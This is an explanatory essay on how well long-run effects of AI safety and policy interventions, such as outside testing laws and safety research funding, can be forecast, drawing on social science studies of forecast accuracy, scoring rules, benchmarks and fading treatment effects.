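# Can Anyone Predict the Long-Run Effects of AI Safety and Policy Interventions?

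## What it takes to predict and check an intervention's effect

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because they act in ways their makers did not intend. AI policy covers the laws, company rules and public programmes that govern such systems. People in both fields spend money and write rules now for effects that may take five, ten or thirty years to appear. An *intervention* is an action meant to change an outcome. The *horizon* of a forecast is the time between making the forecast and the outcome it concerns. Economists, psychologists and statisticians have gathered a fair amount of evidence, most of it from outside AI, on how well anyone can forecast the effects of interventions over long horizons.

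The problem arises, for example, when a legislature decides whether to require outside testing of AI models before release, or when a funder decides whether to pay for a five-year programme of safety research.

Governments are considering new AI safety rules and funding AI safety research. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to an economic development bill, would require large AI developers to hire independent evaluators at least once every 120 days to assess the catastrophic risks of their most capable models. The Senate passed its version of the bill in July, but the House version has no AI provisions. The two chambers have until January 5 to agree, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024)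 announced an initial budget of $50 million over five years for the new institute. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, and total support for that work has reached £27 million.

### State forecasts and impact forecasts

A *state forecast* is a prediction of what the world will be like at some date, for example that by the end of 2030 an AI system will have contributed to an accident that kills a hundred people. An *impact forecast* is a prediction of the difference an intervention makes, compared with what would have happened without it, for example that a testing law will lower the chance of such an accident by three percentage points. David Rhys Bernard drew this distinction in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal he posted on the funding site Manifund.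 He noted that most forecasting research deals with state forecasts, although impact forecasts are more useful to people trying to improve the world.

The discussion under Bernard's proposal contains an example. He wanted to recruit 30 superforecasters, people with top records in past forecasting tournaments. He estimated a 75% chance of succeeding with the grant and a 10% chance without it, so he forecast that the grant would raise his chance of success by 65 percentage points. He got the grant but recruited fewer than 30. This outcome is evidence about the 75% forecast but not the 10% forecast, which applied only if the funders turned him down, so the 65-point difference remains unchecked.

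Statisticians write the effect of an intervention on a single case as Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the outcome with the intervention and Y(0) is the outcome without it. Only one of these outcomes ever occurs. If a legislature passes a testing law and no disaster follows, the testing may have worked, or there may have been nothing for it to catch. Comparing those who adopt testing with those who do not doesn't solve this problem by itself. A company that invites outside testers is probably already more careful, so its better record would be partly due to that care.

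An impact forecast also needs to specify the intervention and what it is being compared with. "Outside testing", for example, can mean several different policies. The Massachusetts amendment schedules evaluations but does not delay releases. A stricter proposal would require developers to submit each model to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, before release. But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The rule would therefore constrain developers only as far as the agency had the staff and tools to keep up. The European Union's code of practice calls for independent evaluators but exempts developers who cannot find any after reasonable efforts, according to *Pre-deployment External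 Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025). New York plans to have a state research centre check the companies' work, as Shanklin (2026) reports in *New York will independently test AI models*.

### How a trial supplies the missing comparison

In a *randomized trial*, chance determines who receives an intervention. The treated and untreated groups are therefore alike on average in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so the untreated group represents what would have happened without the intervention. The difference between the groups' outcomes measures the intervention's average effect, but not its effect on any one person. In a small trial, luck can change that difference considerably.

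One trial tested text messages meant to raise vaccination rates. Behavioural scientists had predicted that the average message would lead 4.5 more people in every hundred to get vaccinated. The actual increase was 2.1 in every hundred, according to *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022).

Trials measure outcomes in different units, such as vaccinations, test marks or dollars. To compare effects across trials, researchers convert them to *standard deviation (SD) units* by dividing the change in the outcome by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome normally varies. If marks on a school test have a standard deviation of 15 points and tutoring raises the average by 3 points, the effect is 3/15, or 0.2 SD.

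This scale can make a large reduction in the risk of a rare event look small. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the standard deviation is the square root of p(1 − p). Halving the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5% is therefore an effect of about 0.05 SD, the same as raising the average on that school test by three quarters of a point.

### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score for a forecast of an effect's size is the *absolute error*, the gap between forecast and result in either direction. The behavioural scientists' absolute error for the average message was 2.4 people per hundred. *Mean squared error* averages the squared gaps, so large misses count for more. Two misses of 0.2 SD give a mean squared error of 0.04, while misses of 0.1 and 0.3 SD, which have the same average, give 0.05.

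Some of a forecaster's measured error comes from noise in the trial. A trial on a limited number of people will give a result slightly different from the true effect, so even a forecaster who knew the true effect would appear to be wrong. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had AI models forecast the results of economics studies, nearly all of them randomized, from plans researchers had registered beforehand. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a mean squared error of 0.021. After Vivalt subtracted the square of each study's standard error, a measure of its noise, the mean was 0.015 on the questions for which a standard error was available.

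Forecasts of whether something will happen need different scores. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Bernard's 75% scores 0.56. The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores −0.22, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, and a forecast of 0% scores minus infinity. The log score therefore penalizes misplaced certainty far more heavily than the Brier score does.

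Both of these are *proper* scoring rules, meaning that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 70% and a worse score, 0.30, from saying 100%. Absolute error rewards exaggeration, because the same person expects an error of 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%.

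*Calibration* is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often the forecaster is right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen, and when the forecaster is 80% sure of each of a set of ranges, about 80% of them contain the result. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. Bernard's single miss at 75% is weak evidence of poor calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster would miss about one in four such forecasts. Bernard himself concluded that he had been overconfident.

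The choice of score can change who appears more accurate. When Bernard compared experienced forecasters' and academics' predictions of effects measured in trials, the forecasters did better on the log score, which assesses the whole range of effects a person considers likely. He found no significant difference in absolute error, which assesses only the middle of that range.

### Why a score needs a benchmark

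A forecaster may score well only because the questions were easy. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* gives the example of predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Anyone can also achieve perfect calibration by forecasting coin flips at 50%.

Vivalt's figures show how much the difficulty of forecasting can vary within one project. Always predicting zero gave a mean squared error of 0.086 on papers released from January 2026 onward, and 0.040 on those released from May onward. The error of an older AI model, GPT-5.1, fell from 0.040 to 0.030 between the same two sets. Both errors fell because the later papers were easier to forecast, not because the rule or the model had improved.

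Forecasters therefore need a *benchmark*, a simple rule they must beat on the same questions to add anything. For impact forecasts, the usual benchmarks are "no effect" and the average effect of similar studies. That average is a kind of *base rate*, which is how often or how strongly similar interventions have worked before. For state forecasts, the usual benchmark is "no change" or a continuation of the past trend. On the papers from May onward, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.021, compared with 0.040 for "no effect" and 0.035 for the average of the other papers. The average had an advantage because Vivalt computed it from results that no forecaster could have seen at the time.

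For the vaccination messages, a forecast of "no effect" would have missed by 2.1 people per hundred, slightly less than the scientists' 2.4. But the messages worked, and a health department that expected no effect would have had no reason to send them. A forecast can be less accurate than a benchmark and still lead to a better decision, particularly when the intervention is cheap.

Someone forecasting the effect of a law on testing AI models can always use "no effect" as a benchmark, but can hardly use the average of similar studies, because few if any such laws have been evaluated. The forecaster would have to use an average from drug or aircraft testing instead and defend the comparison. They would also have to judge how far to move a noisy estimate toward that average, an adjustment statisticians call *shrinkage*.

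### Slow answers

Someone who forecasts events six months ahead can see twenty rounds of results in a decade and adjust after each, while someone who forecasts ten years ahead sees only one. That is too little to learn from, and it comes after the decision has been made. Canada already intends to spend C$50 million on expanding its safety institute, according to Blakes' *Canada's AI for All Strategy*, though the institute's first five years run until late 2029. Illinois's governor signed a law in July 2026 requiring large developers to undergo outside audits of their compliance, but the audit requirement doesn't start until January 2028, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains. Massachusetts legislators have to settle their own bill about a year before that requirement begins.

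Old forecasts can be studied without waiting years for results, but when Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, searched for studies of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, it concluded that it could learn little from them. Many forecasts were too vague to judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast was for the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources for checking it covered only those aged 15 and over. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and few studies allowed comparison with a benchmark. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

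Vagueness is a problem even in research designed to be checkable. Vivalt's project drew 14,103 forecasting questions from the registered plans of 39 papers but could match only 5,307 of them to a reported result.

Bernard partly avoided the long wait for results by using seven trials that were already years old. He showed forecasters the early results, typically from about two years in, and asked them to predict the results at five to ten years, which he would receive within months. This method depends on trials that started long ago, and AI policy has no such stock of trials.

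### Obstacles special to AI

Researchers cannot run a controlled trial of an AI testing law's effect on the whole world, because they have no second world without the law for comparison. Comparing states or countries helps less than it would for a speed limit, because such comparisons work well only when an intervention in one place doesn't affect the others. A developer that fixes a model after an evaluation in Massachusetts will probably sell the same fixed model in Texas, and any laboratory can use a safety method published by Canadian-funded researchers. Funders could still randomize smaller decisions, such as which of several equally promising research proposals to fund, but such a trial would measure the effect of money on research output, not on the safety of AI.

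The technology also changes quickly. An effect measured in one period carries over to another only if the conditions that shape it stay the same. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Future Interventions* (2024) argues that carrying an effect forward in time is harder than carrying it from one population to another, because those conditions can change after the data end. UK AISI acknowledges that methods in its own field that work for today's models "may not hold up tomorrow". Tests can become outdated too, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is already "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

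An intervention's effect is also hard to check when the outcome may never be observed. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and a testing law would halve it. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years is about 90% without the law and about 95% with it. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.05 times as likely if the law halves the risk as if it does nothing, so they should hardly change anyone's opinion of the law. A catastrophe would also be poor evidence, since one could happen whether or not the law reduces the risk. Anyone who wants an answer sooner has to look at something more frequent, such as reported incidents or AI test results, and know how closely it tracks the risk of catastrophe.

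## Experiments in which people forecast trial results due within months

The best evidence on how well people forecast impact comes from trials that produce results within months. Researchers running a trial ask colleagues to predict its results, then compare the predictions with the measured effects.

*Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2016) is an unusually clean test of whether experts can forecast the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 online workers alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. Each worker was randomly assigned to one of 18 versions of the task, which differed in essentially one paragraph of the instructions. Some versions paid a bonus for points, some sent money to charity, and others used only psychological motivation, such as comparing workers with their peers. About 550 people did each version, so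 luck had little influence on the average scores. DellaVigna and Pope showed 208 academic experts the results of three versions (no bonus, 1 cent per 100 points and 10 cents per 100 points) and asked them to forecast the other 15. To prevent leaks, they did not look at those 15 results until the experts had answered.

The average of the 208 forecasts missed by 94 points per version, or 5% of the average score. Its correlation with the results was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect straight-line relation. Individual experts missed by 8% on average, and 96% of them were less accurate than the average forecast.

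### Why averaging helps

Averaging forecasts helps because some are too high and others too low. Suppose a programme gets 4 more people per hundred vaccinated, and two forecasters predict 1 and 6. Their errors are 3 and 2, but the average of their forecasts, 3.5, misses by only 0.5. If they had predicted 6 and 8, their average forecast of 7 would have missed by 3, the same as the average of their separate errors.

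Let b be the error that all forecasters share, and s² the variance of their individual errors. If the individual errors are independent, the expected squared error of an average of n forecasts is b² + s²/n. With b = 2 and s = 4, this is 20 for one forecaster, 7.2 for five and about 4.5 for thirty, and it never falls below 4 however many people take part. Most of the gain comes from the first few forecasters. DellaVigna and Pope likewise found that the average of five experts was much more accurate than a single expert.

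On some versions of the key-pressing task, most of the experts beat the average forecast, but hardly any beat it over all 15.

### One hundred projects

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025, revised April 2026) covers a much wider range of subjects than the single, artificial task of key-pressing, from water-saving messages in Andalusia to cash payments in Chicago. It uses data from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of what their studies will find. The 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 drew 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people, and DellaVigna and Vivalt had results for 66 of the projects.

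Forecasters overestimated effects on average. Even so, the average forecast was a good guide to which effects would turn out larger.

Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in the field of the study did not help. The key-pressing experiment had produced similar results. Full professors did no better than assistant professors, experts with more citations did worse, if anything, and having written a paper on the topic of a treatment made no difference. The experts had expected their most-cited colleagues to do best.

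A forecaster's past accuracy is more informative than their eminence. People who did well on one study on the platform tended to do well on others, so DellaVigna and Vivalt could identify a group of superforecasters. A paid panel of regular forecasters also did better than other users, but people outside the panel who returned often did not. In DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment, students' accuracy on some treatments predicted their accuracy on the rest. The top fifth of undergraduates and doctoral students chosen this way beat the academic experts by 15%. A funder of AI safety research who wants forecasts would probably do better to ask several people and track their accuracy than to look for the most eminent forecaster.

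Forecasters who expressed more confidence were less accurate. Vivalt traces this to a group of overconfident people. When she and DellaVigna compared forecasts made by the same person, the more confident ones tended to be slightly more accurate. So confidence is a poor guide for choosing between advisers, but it helps a little in weighing a single adviser's answers.

### Good rankings, exaggerated sizes

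A forecast can be informative and still be less accurate than a simple rule. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Dillon Bowen compared simple rules with the predictions of 640 behavioural scientists from five earlier studies, including the vaccination messages and the key-pressing experiment. In three of the five studies, the rule was that the intervention would have no effect.

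| What the intervention was meant to raise | Average forecast | Average result | Scientists' mean squared error | Mean squared error of "no effect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym visits per week | 2.5 | about 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Flu vaccinations per 100 people | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Take-up of a service or behaviour, in percentage points | 4.98 | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

The scientists overestimated the effects of all 53 gym treatments. In another study, 76 psychologists estimated the chances that published psychology findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. Their average estimate was 54%, but about 32% of the findings held up. Their Brier score of 0.31 was worse than the 0.25 they would have received by answering 50% every time.

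For the key-pressing experiment, Bowen made predictions by drawing straight lines between the three results the economists had seen, assuming that workers care only about expected pay. The economists did no better than this rule. Bowen and DellaVigna and Pope used the same forecasts and can both be right, because Bowen scored the economists one at a time, while DellaVigna and Pope's most impressive figures are for the average of all the forecasts.

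Averaging the forecasts in the table would not have made them more accurate than predicting "no effect", because the scientists shared the same optimism. For the vaccination messages, averaging would remove much of the mean squared error of 64.24, but the averaged forecast would still be 2.41 people per hundred too high on average. That bias alone contributes 2.41², or 5.8, to the mean squared error, which is more than the 4.80 for "no effect". The same calculation leads to the same conclusion for the other two rows. Bowen points out, however, that the tasks were probably harder than most, since researchers seldom run experiments whose results are obvious.

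Overly optimistic forecasts can still be useful for choosing between interventions. Suppose three programmes raise take-up by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points, and a forecaster predicts 4, 6 and 8. The forecaster ranks the programmes correctly, and the correlation between forecasts and results is 1. But the forecasts are off by 3, 4 and 5 points, which gives a mean squared error of 16.7, while predicting zero every time would have given 4.7. Someone who multiplies every effect by the same factor ranks them all correctly, but has larger errors than someone who predicts no effect if that factor exceeds two. In the table, the average forecast is between about 2 and 15 times the average result.

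A funder who can pay for only one of two programmes mainly needs to know which is more effective. In *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Otis tested how well experts can judge this, using more than 9,000 forecasts by 863 experts of the results of seven large trials. Across 161 pairs of policies, individual experts identified the more effective policy 65% of the time, averages of ten experts 82%, and averages of thirty 86%. In one Swedish trial, a payment of about $24 raised COVID-19 vaccination by just over 4 percentage points, while information about the vaccine raised it by 0.7. Only 55% of individual experts expected the payment to have the larger effect, but averages of ten experts ranked the two correctly 95% of the time.

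Groups did so well there because combining many people's forecasts cancels out their individual errors, so even a slight tendency toward the right answer is enough. For the same reason, a large group is reliably wrong when its members tend toward the wrong answer. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, give an example from an experiment with "lost" wallets. Economists expected people to return 69% of wallets containing no money, 69% of those containing $13 and 66% of those containing $94. People actually returned 39%, 57% and 66%. The economists were exactly right about the fullest wallets but failed to predict that people would return more wallets when they contained more money. Evans and colleagues have collected 104 papers that contain forecasts of research results, and their overall conclusion is less favorable than Otis's. Some ways of combining forecasts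 beat random guessing at choosing between policies, but performance on certain tasks was only weak to moderate.

### Shrinking and weighting

Forecasts that rank effects well but exaggerate them are easy to improve. If the forecaster who predicted 4, 6 and 8 points halved every number, the forecasts would be 2, 3 and 4, each off by 1. The mean squared error would fall from 16.7 to 1, below the 4.7 from predicting no effect each time. Vivalt advises funders, policymakers and researchers who collect forecasts to cut the predicted effects by about half.

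DellaVigna and Vivalt combine this shrinkage with extra weight for accurate forecasters. A standard method weights each person's forecast in inverse proportion to their past mean squared error. Suppose one forecaster with a past error of 0.01 predicts an effect of 0.3 SD, and another with a past error of 0.04 predicts 0.6 SD. The first forecast gets four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast is 0.36 SD, and shrinking it by half gives 0.18 SD.

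The correction matters for planning trials as well as for choosing what to fund. The number of participants a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is meant to detect, so a researcher who expects twice the real effect will recruit about a quarter of the people required.

Halving predicted effects is a rule of thumb from one collection of social science projects, and it would have made some forecasts worse. In the key-pressing experiment, when one treatment outscored another by 100 points, the average forecasts for the two differed by only about 53, so halving that gap would have increased the error. The experts had seen three real results before forecasting, which probably kept their numbers on a realistic scale. Nobody has estimated the right correction for forecasts about AI laws or safety research. An organization that wants one would have to record its own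 forecasts and compare them with the results.

### Whether better information corrects the optimism

An experiment with 280 academics and policy researchers, mostly political scientists, suggests that forecasters may not correct themselves when they hear disappointing news. They forecast the results of a trial in Pakistan in which members of a provincial assembly sent recorded phone messages to their constituents. The calls did not measurably change what people thought of the politicians or the government, and neither had the calls in an earlier pilot. The average forecasts were often more than five times as large as the measured effects.

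Some of the forecasters had first estimated how many people would answer the phone and respond to a question, which was meant to remind them how easily such a programme can fail. This made no difference to the effects they predicted. When the organizers then revealed that the pilot had found nothing, people who claimed no expertise lowered their forecasts, while self-described experts changed theirs much less. The experts may have assumed that the researchers had fixed whatever went wrong in the pilot, since the trial went ahead.

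Giving forecasters a reference number seems to work better. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) asked 127 professional economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to forecast the results of a large experiment on education policy. The households predicted both average outcomes and treatment effects far less accurately than the economists. Giving households a well-chosen reference number improved their forecasts, as did paying them for accuracy. Each helped about as much as having a university education, but the households remained much less accurate than the economists.

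In the key-pressing experiment, too, people without academic training predicted the size of effects less accurately than the experts, but they ranked the treatments just as well. The online workers' average forecast had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the results, compared with 0.83 for the experts. The workers mostly misjudged the general level of the scores. If that pattern holds elsewhere, laypeople's main handicap is not knowing how large effects usually are, and giving them a reference number can partly correct for this.

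In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) varied how they asked for forecasts and found that people gave higher ones when the answer slider covered a wider range. Some of the optimism in this literature may therefore come from the design of the questionnaires.

### How large effects usually are

An intervention's base rate is a good reference number for forecasters, but base rates taken from published research will often be too high.

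*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares the effects of nudges in published academic trials with their effects in trials run for government agencies. Nudges are small changes, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that steer people without forbidding anything or changing what it costs them. In the trials published in academic journals, the average nudge raised take-up of the desired behaviour by 8.7 percentage points, a 33.4% increase over the untreated group. Across all 126 trials run by two large American "nudge units", which test such changes for government agencies, the average effect on the 23 million people involved was 1.4 points, an increase of 8.0%.

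DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between academic and government nudge-unit results to selective publication, made worse by small trials. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group and could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 points or more. If a nudge's true effect is 1.4 points, a trial of that size will usually produce no statistically significant result, meaning one too large to blame on chance. It will produce one mainly when luck has inflated the measured effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that trials without a significant result were only about a tenth as likely to be published, so published effects tend to be inflated. The nudge units typically had about 10,000 people per group and kept records of every trial. Most of the rest of the gap reflects differences in the nudges themselves. For example, academics more often worked face to face,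 while the nudge units relied on letters and emails.

Before releasing these results, DellaVigna and Linos asked 237 people to predict them. The median forecast for the government trials was 4 points, almost three times the real figure. Researchers who had never run a field experiment predicted 5 points, those who had run at least five predicted 3.5, and people working in nudge units predicted 1.95. The nudge unit staff had watched ordinary trials succeed and fail, whether or not anyone published them, which may explain why they seem to be an exception to the finding that expertise doesn't help. They were no better at judging nudges in general, since they put the average published effect at 3.3 points when it was 8.7. Only 28 of the forecasters worked in nudge units, and when Bowen compared forecasters by the number of trials they had run, the differences in bias were not statistically significant.

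Large education trials also find smaller effects than the 0.25 to 0.50 SD that researchers usually consider typical of an educational programme. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 trials with 1.2 million pupils, commissioned by a British and an American funder that publish every result. The mean effect was 0.06 SD and the median 0.03 SD. At the mean effect, a randomly chosen pupil who took part in the programme has a 51.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen pupil who did not.

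Only 23% of the trials found an effect significantly above zero. In 40%, the evidence did not clearly show whether the programme worked, even though the median trial had more than 2,000 pupils. Forecasts can't be scored very precisely against results this uncertain. The best result, 0.74 SD, was far above the average, so a low base rate doesn't rule out an occasional large success.

These programmes were chosen because they looked promising on the evidence available. The British funder required applicants to show evidence that their programme worked, and reviewers assessed it before any trial began. People choose proposals for AI testing laws and safety research in a similar way. Someone forecasting the effects of these proposals should probably start well below those reported in the most encouraging published examples.

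## Experiments in which people forecast effects years later

Someone forecasting a late effect has to judge how large an intervention's initial effect is and how much of it will remain after five or ten years. Two research projects have tested how well people do this. David Rhys Bernard and Philipp Schoenegger asked several hundred people to predict the long-run results of seven trials. Another team returned to villages in Sierra Leone eleven years after an aid programme began there and compared what it found with the predictions of 126 experts.

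### Seven trials and 511 people

*Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (Bernard and Schoenegger, 2024) reports 25,980 forecasts by 511 participants, or about 51 each. Participants forecast the short-run and long-run effects found in seven trials, all of which had measured an effect at least five years later.

The trials appear to be the seven whose surveys are listed together in the Social Science Prediction Platform's *SSPP Archive*. In one, the subject of Bernard, Egger and colleagues' *Long-run general equilibrium effects of cash transfers in Kenya* (2023), researchers gave about $1,000 to each of more than 10,500 poor households in 653 villages. An earlier survey on the same programme, Bernard's *Long-run general equilibrium effects of cash transfers in Kenya* (2022), asked forecasters to predict the effects after six years on households that qualified for the money and on those that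 did not, so they also had to judge how far the money would spread to people who received none.

*Long-run impacts of social signalling for vaccinations in Sierra Leone* (Bernard and Karing, 2023) describes a trial in which children received a coloured bracelet when they were vaccinated, so their parents could show other people that they had taken their children to be vaccinated. Almost every child in the country gets the first of five infant vaccines, but only 69% complete the course by the age of one. In another trial, a boarding school in France offered places by lottery to fairly able students from poor families. The remaining trials covered an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, business training in Togo, financial education in Spain and teaching in the mother tongue in Uganda.

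Each survey took about 15 minutes. One respondent in ten could win up to $100 for accuracy, and anyone who completed at least four surveys could earn another $40. The academics came through the Social Science Prediction Platform and the lay people through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. Bernard offered experienced forecasters $50 an hour, which many turned down. He told Manifund that he had spent $1,100 on them by the time he wrote up a first version in 2023. At his planned rate of two hours each, that would have paid for about eleven people. He had worried that a group much smaller than 30 would be too small for the comparison, but he still found significant differences.

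Experienced forecasters and academics were more accurate than lay people. The experienced forecasters beat the academics on the main measure of accuracy, at least partly because they were better calibrated. In Bernard's 2023 version, all three groups were overconfident, but the experienced forecasters were the least overconfident.

Better calibration can improve the log score, as it did in that version, without reducing absolute error. Suppose two people both think an effect of around 0.2 SD is most likely. The first gives it a 90% chance and gives an effect near zero a 1% chance. The second gives these results 50% and 20%. If the effect turns out to be near zero, their absolute errors are the same, but the first person's log score is −4.6 and the second's is −1.6. If the effect is around 0.2 SD, the first person scores −0.1 and the second −0.7, so the first person gains 0.6 points by being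 more confident, compared with the 3 points they lose if the effect is near zero.

Which of these skills matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two programmes can mostly rely on the most likely effect of each. A legislature deciding whether a law needs a review date needs to know how likely the law is to do nothing, so it would do better to ask people who are honest about their uncertainty.

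Bernard and Schoenegger found some evidence that averaging forecasts made them more accurate, as it does for trials that finish within months. But neither the experienced forecasters nor the academics consistently beat simple benchmarks. The behavioural scientists in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* also failed to do so, although they were predicting results that came much sooner, so the long horizon probably doesn't fully explain the failure.

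Bernard and Schoenegger also tested ways to help people forecast better, randomly assigning participants to receive advice on good forecasting practice, details of the intervention or information about the place where the trial ran. They found no evidence that any of it improved accuracy. German households forecasting an education experiment did improve when researchers gave them a well-chosen reference number. The kind of help may explain the difference, since a description of a school in Uganda makes a programme easier to picture but gives forecasters little idea of how large an effect usually remains after seven years. People may also need more than 15 minutes to make much use of extra material. An adviser with a month to work on one law might use it better, though nobody has shown this for effects years away.

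### Village grants in Sierra Leone after eleven years

The Sierra Leone study, *Long Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2021), tested forecasts of a single programme in more detail. It followed 236 poor rural communities, half of which had been chosen by lottery for a government programme called GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio). From 2005 to 2009, each chosen community received about $5,000, roughly $100 per household, for small projects such as latrines or cement floors for drying crops. Each also received six months of support from staff, who helped set up a development committee and made sure that women and young men had a place on it. The programme's backers hoped that villagers would get into the habit of making decisions together and keep it after the money was gone.

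The researchers measured the results in 2009 and again in 2016. Before analysing the 2016 data, they asked the 126 experts to predict the later effects on a slider from −0.5 to 0.5 SD. The experts included policymakers in Sierra Leone, staff of international agencies such as the World Bank, academics who had worked on similar programmes, and economics students. A randomly chosen subset saw the 2009 results before predicting.

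| Effect, in SD units | Measured in 2009 | Experts' average forecast for 2016 | Researchers' own average forecast | Measured in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and economic activity | 0.298 | 0.218 | 0.147 | 0.204 |
| Local institutions | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.008 | 0.062 |

The experts' average forecast for infrastructure was almost exactly right, missing by 0.014 SD. Carrying the 2009 effect forward would have missed by 0.094 SD, and predicting no effect would have missed by 0.204 SD. For institutions, which included trust, participation and collective action, their average forecast was about 0.03 SD too high. Carrying the 2009 effect forward would have been about 0.03 SD too low, so the experts did no better than that rule.

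Individual forecasts of the effect on infrastructure ranged from 0 to 0.5 SD, so a minister who had asked only one expert could have been badly misled. Casey and colleagues report a standard error of 0.126 for the average forecast, but this must be the standard deviation of the individual forecasts, because so many forecasts in so narrow a range would give a much smaller standard error. A typical expert was therefore off by roughly 0.1 SD, half the size of the effect.

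The researchers had worked on GoBifo for about a decade, but they were too pessimistic on both counts and predicted its effects no better than the wider panel did.

Forecasts of the effect on institutions varied greatly between groups. Policymakers and students in Sierra Leone predicted about 0.25 SD, roughly four times the measured effect. Policymakers and students in rich countries were about right on average. Of 23 economics and political science faculty, 11 predicted exactly zero, which lies outside the 95% confidence interval around the result. The overall average of 0.095 therefore depends on how many people from each group responded, and it would have been higher with more Sierra Leonean policymakers.

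The local policymakers' optimism could affect how aid money is spent. The World Bank alone put $85 billion into programmes of this type over two decades, partly to make village government more democratic. Casey and colleagues think this optimism about institutional change would be a problem if it is why such programmes stay popular. It would matter less if policymakers mainly want the buildings and drying floors, which did last.

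The experts, including those who had seen the 2009 results, expected the effect on institutions to be larger in 2016. They had reason to, since some critics of the first evaluation had argued that institutions change slowly and that four years was too short to judge. The measured effect did rise, from 0.028 to 0.062 SD, but the researchers could not rule out chance. They also had less money in 2016 and left out the household surveys, so the two figures come from different sets of questions. On the questions asked in the same way both times, the effect fell from 0.086 to 0.064, so whether the experts were right about the direction of change depends on which comparison is used.

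### A grant competition that nearly everyone entered

The experts' worst forecast was on a much simpler question, how many communities would apply for a grant. In 2016 the district councils offered grants of $2,500 for local projects, and a village could apply by submitting a three-page proposal. The experts predicted that 42% of communities would apply. One expert thought $2,500 was "just too small an amount" to attract enough communities. 98% applied, more than any of the experts had predicted.

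The experts answered at about the time the competition was taking place, so a long horizon can't explain this miss. This was a state forecast, of how many villages would enter, rather than a forecast of GoBifo's effects. But a forecaster who misjudges what people will do anyway will also misjudge how much an intervention can add, and here the error carried over into an impact forecast. The experts expected communities that had been through GoBifo to enter at a rate about 7 percentage points higher than the others. The researchers found no such difference, and there was little room for one because nearly every village entered.

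In this study, one average forecast was excellent, another was right or badly wrong depending on the group, and everybody got a third wrong. Casey and colleagues write that it "remains unclear (to us)" how to tell beforehand which predictions to trust. The amount of disagreement among experts would not have been a safe guide, because they disagreed widely about infrastructure, where their average was accurate, and all of them predicted too low a result for the competition.

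### Two ways for an effect to fade

Long-run effects are hard to forecast partly because an effect can shrink either when the treated group loses its gains or when the comparison group catches up. In Sierra Leone, the villages in the GoBifo programme lost much of what they had gained. In 2009, about 46% of the comparison villages had a development committee, and GoBifo had raised the rate by 40 percentage points, to about 86%. By 2016, the comparison rate had barely changed, at 43%, but only about 60% of GoBifo villages still had a committee, so the programme's effect had fallen to 17 points.

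*The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multi-Faceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia* (Barker, Karlan and colleagues, 2023) reports on very poor households that had received livestock, training and access to savings accounts. After seven years the effects on wealth and consumption were still meaningful, but smaller than after two or three years. They had shrunk mainly because living standards rose in the households that had received nothing. The treated households had not become worse off on measures such as food security.

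A forecaster therefore has to predict what will happen both with the intervention and without it, and can get the effect wrong even if the first prediction is right. For example, a law on testing AI models could seem to become less effective if developers in states without the law start testing because customers or insurers demand it. The difference between states with and without the law would shrink, even though testing under the law was as good as ever.

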